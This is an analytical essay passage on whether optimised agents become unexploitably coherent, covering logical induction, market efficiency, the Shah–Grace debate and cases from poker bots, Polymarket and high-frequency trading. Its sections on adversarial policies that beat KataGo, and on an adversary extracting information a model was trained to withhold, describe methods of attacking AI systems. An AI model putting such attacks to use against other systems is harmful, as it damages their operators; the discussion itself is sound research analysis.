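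A defender must do more computation than these traders. If it could calculate its prices in polynomial time, a trader could too. The trader could then work out in advance whether each day's paradoxical sentence was true and make at least 50 cents per bet, waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next. Continuity wouldn't prevent this, because the trader would calculate the price itself instead of reacting to the posted one. By the same reasoning, a trader can exploit any computable agent that must post a price for such sentences if the trader has enough computation to run the agent's algorithm.

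Stronger traders can also exploit the agent without using paradoxes. Suppose that on day n the agent prices the claim that the 2ⁿth digit of π is a 7, and that it settles on 10 cents because no polynomial-time method predicts these digits. A trader with time to compute the digit can buy when it is a 7, gaining 90 cents, and sell when it isn't, gaining 10. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, this trader makes an average of 18 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method also works with larger or smaller classes of traders. The larger the class, the smarter the inductor and the longer it takes to run.

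### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical inductors set prices but don't choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that makes an endless series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each. Instead of resisting a class of traders, this agent has to give a fair trial to a class of hypotheses. At each decision a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own choice and its own estimate of the reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

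- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must go on testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1. The hypothesis "take the 0.6" always predicts its reward correctly, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must rise to at least 0.6. Its average reward can't be lower than its average estimate, so that must also be at least 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays only 0.5 on average, so the agent must learn to take the 0.6 almost every time.

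More generally, if there is always an option with a guaranteed reward, and some hypothesis in the class can identify it, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. However, the guarantee allows total losses to grow without limit, as long as the average loss per decision approaches zero. For example, an agent that loses 1 unit at decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost 1,000 units after a million decisions, which is only 0.001 per decision. The logical induction criterion would forbid such losses if a trader in its class were collecting them at limited risk.

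Oesterheld and colleagues also work out how much computation the agent needs. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, an agent can meet both conditions in that time multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. It can't meet them within the limit itself, because some hypothesis could then run the agent's program, recommend an option that the agent was not going to choose, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

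When two of these agents play a game against each other, the theory guarantees only that each gets at least its "maximin" payoff in the long run. This is the most an agent can be sure of from a single fixed choice, whatever the other does. Almost any pattern of play that gives both agents more than this is possible. They may learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In other games, one agent may get barely more than its maximin payoff while the other takes most of the gains.

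Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their criterion would also make the agent's beliefs coherent, as logical induction does. Their agents are therefore protected against money extraction, at least on average, without any proof that they are coherent.

### Markets that only some traders can beat

Yudkowsky modelled epistemic efficiency on the stock market. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) argues that market efficiency is itself relative to the traders, and that we should always say which traders we mean. It calls a market efficient with respect to certain resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy using only those resources makes a profit. So a hedge fund may be able to beat a market that looks efficient to an amateur.

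They work this out for traders who remember only the last few price changes. In the simplest case, prices follow a three-day cycle. On each of the first two days the price goes up or down by 1 at random, and the change on day 3 is the product of the other two:

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

A trader who remembers only one change can't profit, because a rise and a fall are equally likely after any single change. A trader who remembers two can multiply them and bet on the result. The bet is always right on day 3 and right half the time on other days, so the trader profits on average. Similarly, any two of the three claims about A, B and C can be true or false in any combination, but together they determine the third. For every memory length, Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market that is efficient for traders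 with that much memory but not for traders who can remember one more change.

These are expected profits, and the trader can lose money on any of the random days, so the example doesn't involve a sure loss. It also concerns a market, which needn't have preferences of its own, coherent or incoherent. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) builds on this framework and makes the more ambitious claim that whether traders can profit from past prices depends on whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time solutions.

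Hasanhodzic and colleagues also show that weak traders can create opportunities for strong ones. In their model, a trader who correctly predicts the direction of a price change makes that change smaller. They construct a market with two equally large price movements in each cycle. A low-memory trader can predict only one of them, and by trading on it makes it slightly smaller than the other. A high-memory trader can then use the difference in size to tell which half of the cycle it is in, which raises its gain, counted as correct predictions minus wrong ones, from 2 per cycle to 4. If another high-memory trader had gone first, both movements would have shrunk equally and the gain would have stayed at 2.

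If something similar happened in AI development, fixing the inconsistencies that humans can exploit could create new ones that machines can exploit. But Hasanhodzic and colleagues designed this market to produce the effect, and they don't estimate how often it would happen elsewhere.

### Applying the theories to AI systems

These theories show that an agent can resist one precisely defined class of exploiters and still lose to another, and that an agent with limited computation can in principle resist a large class. This supports reading Yudkowsky's thesis as relative to human observers, but it doesn't show that machines could exploit any existing AI system that humans can't exploit.

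Only the ladder directly yields a practical test. A researcher can ask a system for its probabilities on a few hundred related claims and calculate its exploitability at level 2 or 3. A good result covers only those claims at those levels, and a system that passes at level 3 might still fail on a ring of five claims. By contrast, a researcher could never prove from a finite record of a system's behaviour that it fails the logical induction criterion, because a system that makes any number of early mistakes could still learn later. For the same reason, knowing that a system meets the criterion would not help us predict how it will behave next year.

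Training also differs from the procedures in these proofs. A logical inductor revises its prices every day against a growing list of traders, whereas a language model whose weights stay fixed after training does not. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a system that meets either criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as impractical and leave open the empirical question of whether approximations would work well. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation such a reasoner would need for a given task.

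Polynomial time also doesn't separate humans from machines. A data centre and a person with a pencil can both carry out polynomial-time strategies, though the data centre is much faster. Fixed differences in speed don't matter in the theory of logical induction, because even a very slow trader with a good strategy makes unlimited gains in the long run. But in a contest that lasts an hour, a millionfold difference in speed could decide who exploits whom. To compare human and machine exploiters, we would need results for fixed amounts of time and computation, which these asymptotic theorems don't provide.

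## The argument from human-relative efficiency, premise by premise

Yudkowsky's thesis that highly optimised agents will look coherent depends on a chain of five claims:

1. An incoherent agent will, in some situations, do worse by its own preferences than it could have done.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes such losses wherever they are cheap to detect and avoid.
3. Whatever humans can work out in advance about the agent's mistakes, the agent can work out too.
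4. So humans will not foresee any significant violation of coherence in a highly optimised agent.
5. So humans should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

The first two claims don't mention humans. Claim 3 compares the agent's reasoning only with ours, so claim 4 is only about what humans will foresee. Rohin Shah's summary of the argument, which he goes on to criticise in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), has the same restriction. He notes that an agent may leave some failures alone because fixing them isn't worth it, in which case "we will not be able to notice any exploitable failures".

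That phrase doesn't specify an exploiter. If claims 1 to 4 are true, no human can plan in advance to profit from the agent's incoherence, although a human who makes thousands of random offers might still find a way by chance. Exploiters who can work out more than humans can might still be able to plan it. To conclude that no one can exploit the agent, we would also need a premise that Yudkowsky doesn't claim, which is that the agent or its makers have already removed every flaw that any exploiter it meets could find.

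### What counts as a loss

Shah's main objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If we know what an agent would do after every possible history, we can assign a utility of 1 to the action it would take at each point and 0 to every alternative. By that measure, the agent always does as well as it can. A traveller who pays $150 for three taxi rides and ends up back in Berkeley might have wanted exactly that trip. Shah's own examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". He sees no particular way to exploit either, and doubts that the twitching robot has any preferences to exploit.

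If we can choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour, nothing an agent does can count as a loss, so claim 1 is empty. Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent system that behaved like his examples, but he points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI systems, which the coherence theorems alone don't imply.

Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has, not just on those an observer could read into its behaviour. She imagines an AI called Assistant-Bot that arranges a gym membership for its owner. It offers to pay $5 a week, then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for something worse than the $5 membership, because its owner can't go to the morning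 classes or use the gym during the day.

If Assistant-Bot really just wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own preferences. An observer could instead say that it wanted this exact series of deals. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple has a conflict to resolve because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, while the other is enjoying the car.

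So a record of trades can't prove exploitation by itself. The gym's sales bot may have exploited Assistant-Bot or given it what it wanted. To tell which, we need separate evidence of what the agent values, such as its instructions or its choices in simpler cases.

Some defenders of Yudkowsky's argument have since replied to Shah differently, using reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. If the reward depends on results, training discourages going in circles because doing so wastes time and money. Training would also discourage a preference for circular journeys for their own sake, because a system with that preference would earn less reward.

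Critics answer that this argument is sound but relies on an extra premise, that the system cares about outcomes. Only with that premise do the coherence arguments imply that a capable system will stop wasting resources. Developers do train current systems on results, for example on whether a program passes its tests, so the premise seems reasonable for many of them. It also makes claim 1 depend on the training environment. If the environment contains no sellers, or none who make the right offers in the right order, a system can keep circular preferences without losing any reward.

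The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can avoid such losses even if its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a holiday, and adding $10 to the painting doesn't change this. No utility function fits these preferences, because if the painting and the holiday had equal utility, an extra $10 would make the painting better.

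A trader might try to exploit this. The agent starts with the painting and $10, and the trader offers the holiday in exchange for both. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers the painting alone for the holiday, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with the painting but without the $10. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent remembers giving up the painting and $10, so it refuses the painting alone and keeps the holiday.

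This rule depends on the agent remembering the first offer. A trader who can erase the agent's memory between the two offers still gains $10. So does a trader who makes the second offer to another copy of the agent that acts for the same owner and doesn't know about the first offer. If an AI agent starts every session with no record of earlier ones, a trader can simply make the second offer in a new session. Traders who can come back may therefore be able to exploit agents with incomplete preferences, even if traders who meet them only once can't.

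A commenter under the essay objects that Thornley needs to make a stronger case against complete preferences and consider other ways to construct Dutch books. Erasing the agent's memories is one way a trader could do so, but it requires more access to the agent than an ordinary money pump does.

Money pumps also usually assume that the agent judges each trade separately. *a confusion about preference orderings* distinguishes preferring one state to another from being willing to move only from worse states to better ones. An agent that can plan may pass through a state it dislikes to reach its favourite. For the same reason, it may refuse a trade that looks attractive by itself. If the traveller in Berkeley knows that it will want all three taxi rides, it can compare the end of the trip with staying at home and refuse the first ride. A seller who mentions only one ride at a time may still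 succeed, because the traveller can't take into account rides it doesn't foresee.

Claim 1 is therefore true of many incoherent agents, but only under certain assumptions about what they value, what they remember and how far ahead they can see. Their memory and foresight also depend on the exploiter, who may be able to erase the agent's memory or hide the next offer.

### Whose exploitation supplies the pressure

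Yudkowsky leaves open whether training, programmers or the agent itself will remove the losses. Reinforcement learning or an evolutionary process could remove them without any understanding of the problem. Arbital's article points out that nobody needs to care about rationality for any of this to happen, because clear losses in particular cases are enough. Yudkowsky adds that an advanced agent would presumably learn the coherence theorems and recognise the general pattern, as people have.

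Claim 2 is more plausible because so many processes could remove incoherence. But a process that responds to particular losses can act only on losses that happen while it is running. Yudkowsky admits a possible exception, in which some kind of optimisation is strong enough to produce an advanced agent and yet sure to overlook a particular form of incoherence. He adds that the agent would also have to tolerate the flaw, or it would remove the flaw itself. A flaw that only a very capable exploiter could use seems a good candidate for this exception, provided no such exploiter was present during training.

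Grace also wrote AI Impacts' page on coherence arguments, which lists conditions that must hold for an agent to become more coherent without outside intervention:

- Detection: the agent can detect the incoherence.
- Stakes: the realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
- Motive: the possibility of loss makes the agent want to become coherent.
- Ability: the agent can alter its own preferences.

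Whether each condition holds may depend on who exploits the agent. Grace notes that an agent can have difficulty detecting its own incoherence, because the incoherence may be a logical relationship between all of its preferences, which it may not be able to examine directly. It can find out more easily by losing money. But the agent with three claims that can't all be true never suffers a sure loss to traders who combine only two contracts, so it could trade with them for years without seeing any sign of a problem. To discover it, the agent would have to meet a trader who uses three contracts or check the three claims together itself.

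The stakes depend on which exploiters the agent expects to meet. Take the earlier example of a flaw that costs an agent $5 on average over 1,000 random offers, but $50,000 if an exploiter chooses the offers. Suppose finding and fixing the flaw would cost $500. An agent that expects only random offers should leave it alone, but even a 2% chance of meeting the exploiter raises the expected loss to about $1,000, which makes the repair worthwhile. A sensible agent may therefore keep a flaw for years and then regret it when a new kind of exploiter appears.

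An agent that loses money may also have no motive to change. Grace mentions the odd possibility that the agent concludes losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that were each good. A more ordinary reason is that someone else bears the loss. Assistant-Bot spends its owner's money, and if its maker earned a commission on gym memberships, the maker would have little reason to correct it.

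A language model whose weights stay fixed after training lacks the ability to rewrite its own preferences, even if it can identify the problem. It may be able to keep notes or follow a new instruction, but otherwise its developers must retrain it. Exploiters who appear after its release can then influence only later versions.

Grace considers two routes to coherence besides self-correction. The people or processes that create an agent may favor greater coherence, and coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones. Both routes depend on which losses occur or which ones the makers anticipate.

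Makers are also trying to get what they want, which isn't quite the same as trying to make the AI coherent. In one of Grace's examples, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences may be coherent, since a red ball on a Tuesday can count as a different thing from one on a Wednesday. The owner still has a reason to change them, but has no such reason to fix an incoherence that has never affected anything the owner cares about.

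Grace concludes that there is pressure towards coherence but that nobody knows how strong it is. It hasn't been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as their choices in the Allais paradox show. She adds that we can't simply draw the same conclusion about machines, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution that long.

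So claim 2 is about the exploiters that have already influenced an agent, through its own experience, its training or its makers' expectations. If these were mostly humans and simple programs, optimisation will mostly have removed the flaws that those exploiters can use. If developers start to train their systems against strong AI adversaries, optimisation will remove more flaws.

### What the agent can work out for itself

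Claim 3 is most convincing when someone can foresee the mistake by reasoning alone. If a person can see that an agent's preferences would lead it to pay for circular taxi rides, an agent that reasons at least as well and knows its own preferences can see it too. Yudkowsky adds that any violation large enough for humans to care about will do enough damage to be worth removing.

But people can predict an agent's behaviour without reasoning better than it does. Suppose a company puts 10,000 copies of an agent through the same negotiation, and 300 of them accept a deal and then pay to reverse it. The company can expect about 30 such mistakes from the next 1,000 copies. A copy that hasn't seen these results may be unable to find the problem by reasoning, because each choice seems reasonable at the time. Claim 3 therefore requires the agent to have our information as well as our reasoning ability.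 The company could provide that information by giving the agent the results or training it on them.

Arbital's article gives an example of an agent that lacks only a piece of reasoning. Suppose A is a mathematical theorem and B is a lemma, a smaller result that is very useful for proving A. When asked how likely A is, the agent may give a lower number than it later gives for "A and B", because the mention of B helped it see why A is true. Yet "A and B" can't be more likely than A. Yudkowsky doesn't regard this as a full violation, since the agent never holds both opinions at once. A human observer could still point out the discrepancy afterwards.

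A trader could profit from it. Suppose the agent first prices a contract on A at 30 cents and would price a contract on "A and B" at 45 cents after hearing about B. Each contract pays $1 if its claim is true. The trader buys the first contract from the agent, mentions B, and then sells it the second contract:

| | Paid or received for contracts | Contract on A | Contract on "A and B" | Trader's profit |
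|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | +$0.15 | +$1 | −$1 | $0.15 |
| A true, B false | +$0.15 | +$1 | none | $1.15 |
| A false | +$0.15 | none | none | $0.15 |

The trader makes at least 15 cents whatever the truth about A and B. But to plan the trade, the trader has to know a helpful lemma before the agent thinks of it. If the agent is a better mathematician than any human, people will rarely manage this. Another AI system that has already proved the theorem could do it easily, and could repeat it with other theorems.

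Yudkowsky uses the example to separate two versions of his thesis. In the stronger version, theorists will find some standard of rationality for agents with limited computation, and advanced agents will appear to humans to obey it strictly. He considers this quite plausible but notes that nobody knows what the standard would be. Logical induction is one candidate, but it allows any number of early mistakes. In the weaker version, humans won't be able to predict any large violation in advance. He thinks practical conclusions should rest on the weaker version, which is claim 4.

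Some of his other loopholes also affect claim 4. If an incoherence does the agent no harm, the agent has no reason to spend even a little computation removing it, so humans might be able to predict it. People might also create a powerful agent without much optimisation, by running known algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power and preventing the result from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky also considers it highly probable that at least some designs for highly optimised minds would look incoherent to humans.

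He also allows that something better than probability theory and decision theory might exist. Humans could foresee incoherent behaviour for that reason only if they knew the alternative and it led to something like a circular trip. These loopholes would let humans see incoherence that claim 4 rules out. They don't concern flaws that humans miss but other exploiters find, because claim 4 was not meant to exclude those.

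### From "no human" to "no one"

An advanced agent might search for its own flaws before anyone else does. It has some advantages in this search, since it may be able to inspect its own workings, test itself in private and correct what it finds. The theory of logical induction supports this idea, because the agent it describes resists a class of traders by simulating them. But the agent has to do more computation than the traders it resists.

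An agent that tests itself by trial and error may miss a flaw that an exploiter with a larger search budget would find. AI systems may well be able to search more thoroughly than any human opponent, but they can't all search more thoroughly than one another.

Self-inspection can also fail because the agent can find only the inconsistencies that its method can detect. If the agent with three inconsistent claims checks its beliefs only in pairs, it will never find the inconsistency. An exploiter with less computation but a different method might find it at once. To rule out this kind of exploitation, the agent would have to be able to find every inconsistency that its opponents could find, which is a stronger requirement than being more intelligent than they are.

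Developers could instead train the agent against strong exploiters. This would create the pressure that was missing when the agent had dealt only with humans. Its success depends on how closely the exploiters in training resemble those the agent meets later. A fixed agent also gives later exploiters an advantage. If a company releases an agent in January and doesn't update it until December, other developers have eleven months to build exploiters specifically for it.

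Commercial demand will push developers part of the way towards building coherent systems. A system that carries out tasks over weeks has to keep working towards the same goal without undoing its own work. It must also resist customers, suppliers and other agents who try to trick it into doing something else, such as emptying its bank account. People would pay much more for a system that could do this, so developers have a strong reason to build one.

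But this reason doesn't extend to every exploiter. A system can withstand ordinary counterparties and still be easy to exploit for an adversary who controls the model and the software around it. Suppose a model contains information about who won the 2024 US elections, but developers train it to deny this. An adversary with full control can choose everything the model reads, restart it after every failed attempt and examine its internals. A model could be very good at its job and still reveal the information under these conditions, because its job never required it to resist such treatment.

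The demand for reliable work also applies to the whole process, not just the model. For example, an AI purchasing agent might make foolish trades when the right supplier asks, while a separate program blocks any purchase that costs more than an earlier quote for the same item. The company would then lose little, and its managers would have less reason to retrain the model. An exploiter who got around the separate program could still take advantage of the model's foolish trades, because nobody had needed to fix them.

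Even if closing holes is no harder than finding one, someone may still be able to exploit an agent with many separate flaws, because its makers have to fix every flaw and an exploiter needs to find only one that remains. Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, its makers have a 99% chance of finding and fixing each, and all the chances are independent. The chance that the makers remove every flaw is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An exploiter who is much worse at searching, with only a 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw, has about a 39% chance of finding at least one.

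However, some repairs remove many inconsistencies at once. Imagine a trading agent that deals in 100 goods and has memorised a separate exchange rate for each of the 4,950 pairs. Any three goods might form a profitable circle of trades, so there are 161,700 groups of three to check, as well as longer circles. But if the agent gives each good a single price and calculates every exchange rate from those prices, no circle can make a profit. The agent needs only 100 prices and doesn't have to find the old inconsistencies first, so becoming fully coherent may take less work than finding them.

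This is probably the best argument that a capable agent could become impossible for anyone to exploit, because it doesn't depend on who the exploiter is. It works when the agent can state its preferences in a simple form, such as a list of prices, and reliably act on them. A system that learned its habits from large amounts of data may have no such list, and might not use one in every situation if given it. The prices would also have to reflect what the agent or its owner wants, because consistent prices can still be wrong and lead to bad trades.

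So none of these arguments establishes the missing premise for advanced agents in general. Each supports it under certain conditions: the agent searches more thoroughly than its opponents, it trained against opponents like those it will meet, or it can derive its choices from something as simple as a price list. A forecaster who says that no one will be able to exploit a particular system should be able to say which of these conditions the system meets.

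### Reasoning as if the agent were coherent

Claim 5 makes the thesis useful to forecasters, and Yudkowsky calls it "a final implicit step". In the Arbital article, he writes that he doesn't yet see a relevant case where it would fail, but that any such case would be another loophole in the argument.

The claim confuses being unable to identify a flaw with not knowing whether one exists. Someone may be unable to name a single bug in a million-line program and still be almost certain that it has some. For most purposes, such as predicting what the program will do when an ordinary customer uses it, they can assume that it works as intended. But they shouldn't assume this when deciding how much to pay for insurance against hackers, because a hacker might find a bug that they can't.

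The same applies to forecasts about AI systems. Suppose two AI systems negotiate on behalf of two companies, and no human can find an inconsistency in either. If we assume both are fully coherent, neither will agree to a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. But if we think there is a 10% chance that one can find a flaw in the other worth $1 million, we should expect an average loss of $100,000, even though we can't describe the trades. This forecast is consistent with claim 4 because it doesn't predict any specific violation.

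Yudkowsky's advice is more cautious than claim 5. He advises people who describe the behaviour of advanced agents not to depict them as visibly and specifically incoherent. This advice follows from claim 4 alone. He also writes that a safe method of developing AI shouldn't depend on an advanced agent becoming coherent, unless the developers have further safeguards, because there might be some unknown alternative to probability theory and decision theory. Developers have another reason to be cautious, which is that stronger exploiters might exist. This matters particularly if they plan to use one AI system to guard money or computers against another.

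## Flaws that machines found and humans had missed

Machines have beaten strong opponents by finding weaknesses that skilled people had overlooked. They have also profited from weaknesses that people knew about but were too slow to exploit. Few of these weaknesses were incoherence in the strict sense, because an agent can have coherent beliefs and preferences and still play a game badly. Game theorists have a separate measure of how much a player can lose by playing badly.

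### Poker programs and their best responses

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player's exploitability is the average amount it loses to a best response, the strategy that does best against that player. (If the rules favour one side, we count only how much worse the player does than it would with perfect play.) In rock-paper-scissors for $1 a game, a player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even against everyone, so its exploitability is zero. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses an average of 25 cents a game to someone who always plays paper, since paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

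The player who favours rock may be coherent, since it might believe that most people choose scissors, which would make rock a sensible choice. It also loses only on average, because an opponent who plays paper will sometimes meet scissors. Exploitability in this sense measures a strategic weakness, and a player can be highly exploitable without being open to a Dutch book.

The best poker programs of the mid-2010s aimed for a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. In a game like this, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. But two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to solve. Developers therefore grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, solved that smaller game and translated the answer back into the full one. Nobody could calculate a best response to the result either, so developers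 compared programs by playing them against each other. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand decided every match between the top three. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four programs against a simple exploiter. After each of the program's actions, the exploiter asks how likely the program would have been to take that action with each possible pair of private cards. From the answers it works out which cards the program probably holds. It then makes the bet with the best expected result, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. Its highest average winnings against each program were:

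| Program | Loss per hand, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 3.30 |
| Folding every hand | 0.75 |

All four programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. These losses are lower bounds, since a true best response would win at least as much as the simple exploiter did. Lisý and Bowling illustrate the gap with a player that always calls. When each side has 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything on the better half of its hands. It wins three quarters of those bets, so it gains 200 × ½ × (¾ − ¼) = 50 big blinds per hand. The simple exploiter won only 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead.

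The exploiter looks only one action ahead, but it has the advantage of being able to check what a program would have done with every other hand. A professional at the table sees only the program's bets and would have to play a great many hands to infer the same thing.

A failed attack can also make an exploitable program look safe. Another program in the tests did not group hands, but its strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. When the exploiter was limited to those four actions, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, even though a full best response using the same actions would have won 0.09. When the exploiter could choose among 56 bet sizes, it won 2.40 per hand.

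Near-perfect play is possible in a smaller game. Limit hold'em, which fixes the size of every bet, has about 10¹⁴ decision points. In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved it, using more than 900 years of processor time. A later program called Libratus beat top professionals at the no-limit game, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Those wins are evidence of strength against people, but they don't measure how much Libratus would lose to a best response.

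### A Go strategy that people could learn

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, it learned to win over 97% of games against a version much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

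KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary rarely won, but further training raised its win rate to 47% against the new network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: longer training on these positions, nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn, and a different type of neural network. New adversaries won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against them, respectively. The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% against the second defence won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions, although another adversary won 42% against a much deeper search.

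KataGo's strategic weakness came from misjudging who was winning. Someone who recognised the trap could have bet against KataGo at its own odds, but they would have profited from better information, like the bookmaker who had already seen Betty's coin.

Finding the flaw and using it took very different abilities. The search took the equivalent of about 2,200 days, or six years, on a single graphics processor, but a strong player could use the result after reading the game records. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had played against it and used it for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. People also adapted the attack well to other programs. The adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program it hadn't trained against, but the expert beat Leela Zero, and other players have used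 ring attacks on several more programs.

Before 2022, KataGo probably looked efficient relative to human players, in Yudkowsky's sense. Afterwards, a person could predict a particular blunder and win by provoking it, although KataGo hadn't changed and people hadn't become better at Go in general. So one discovery by a machine can quickly turn "no human can exploit this system" from true to false. Anyone who bases a forecast on the human benchmark should specify whether the humans can learn from machines that have attacked the system, just as they should specify whether the humans can use computers.

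### Price gaps that people are too slow to use

Flaws in financial markets, by contrast, are often common knowledge, but few traders can use them. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two securities that both track the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract and an investment fund. Their prices normally move together, but the correlation vanishes over a single millisecond. If the futures price rises, a fast enough trader can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

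According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while its profitability stayed constant. Faster machines made the opportunities shorter. A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react, so unaided humans couldn't use even the earlier ones.

This complicates the idea that exploiting a flaw removes it. Traders competed over who would collect the money, but the opportunity kept coming back. Budish and colleagues blame exchanges' practice of handling orders one at a time, which always rewards whoever arrives first. They propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. This would remove much of the reward for being a few milliseconds faster, without making any trader cleverer.

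The races have continued at shorter time scales. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill examined messages sent to a stock exchange, including the failed orders that ordinary trading records leave out, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. They found about one race per minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. The races most commonly lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second.

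The flaw here is slowness. Every price may have been right when a trader posted it, and the trader loses because conditions changed before they could withdraw it. A dealer who quotes both securities has inconsistent prices for a few milliseconds, but would correct them at once if possible.

### Inconsistent prices on Polymarket

Prediction markets come closer to a real Dutch book. On Polymarket, people trade contracts on future events, and observers often read the prices as probabilities. Suppose three candidates are running for one office. A "No" contract on a candidate pays $1 if that candidate loses. If the three "No" contracts cost 64, 65 and 66 cents, a trader can buy the set for $1.95. Two candidates must lose, so the set pays $2 and the trader is sure to make 5 cents.

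*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders extracted about $39.6 million from inconsistent prices in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from buying or selling both "Yes" and "No" on the same question, and $29 million from sets of rival outcomes like the three candidates. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made $8.2 million, about a fifth of the total. The paper describes the largest accounts as behaving like bots, but two of the top ten made only about 200 transactions each, which a person could have done by hand.

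The researchers also looked for inconsistencies between separate markets, such as one on who wins an election and another on the winning margin. These are harder to find because someone must first notice that the questions are logically connected. A language model compared 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections and classed 1,576 as dependent. After an automatic check and a manual review, 13 pairs remained. The model helped the researchers, but at least some traders had already found these connections and made money from five of the pairs, though the sums listed for individual pairs add up to only about $95,000.

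The headline figure probably greatly overstates sure profits. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter criteria to the same twelve months and found $291,424. They left out trades in "Yes" and "No" on the same question, which removes the $10.6 million, because Polymarket's two lists of offers are mirror images. In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the lists, and these looked like faults in the data feed. Their figure is still only about 1% of the other $29 million.

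Most of the remaining difference comes from timing. Saguillo and colleagues grouped trades that an account made within about an hour. For example, a trader might buy "Yes" at 40 cents, see the price rise to 55 cents after some news, and then buy "No" at 45 cents. The pair costs 85 cents and will pay $1, but the prices were consistent at every moment, and the trader would have lost money if the news had gone the other way. Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only if the trader bought a complete set within ten minutes, or bought contracts and exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds.

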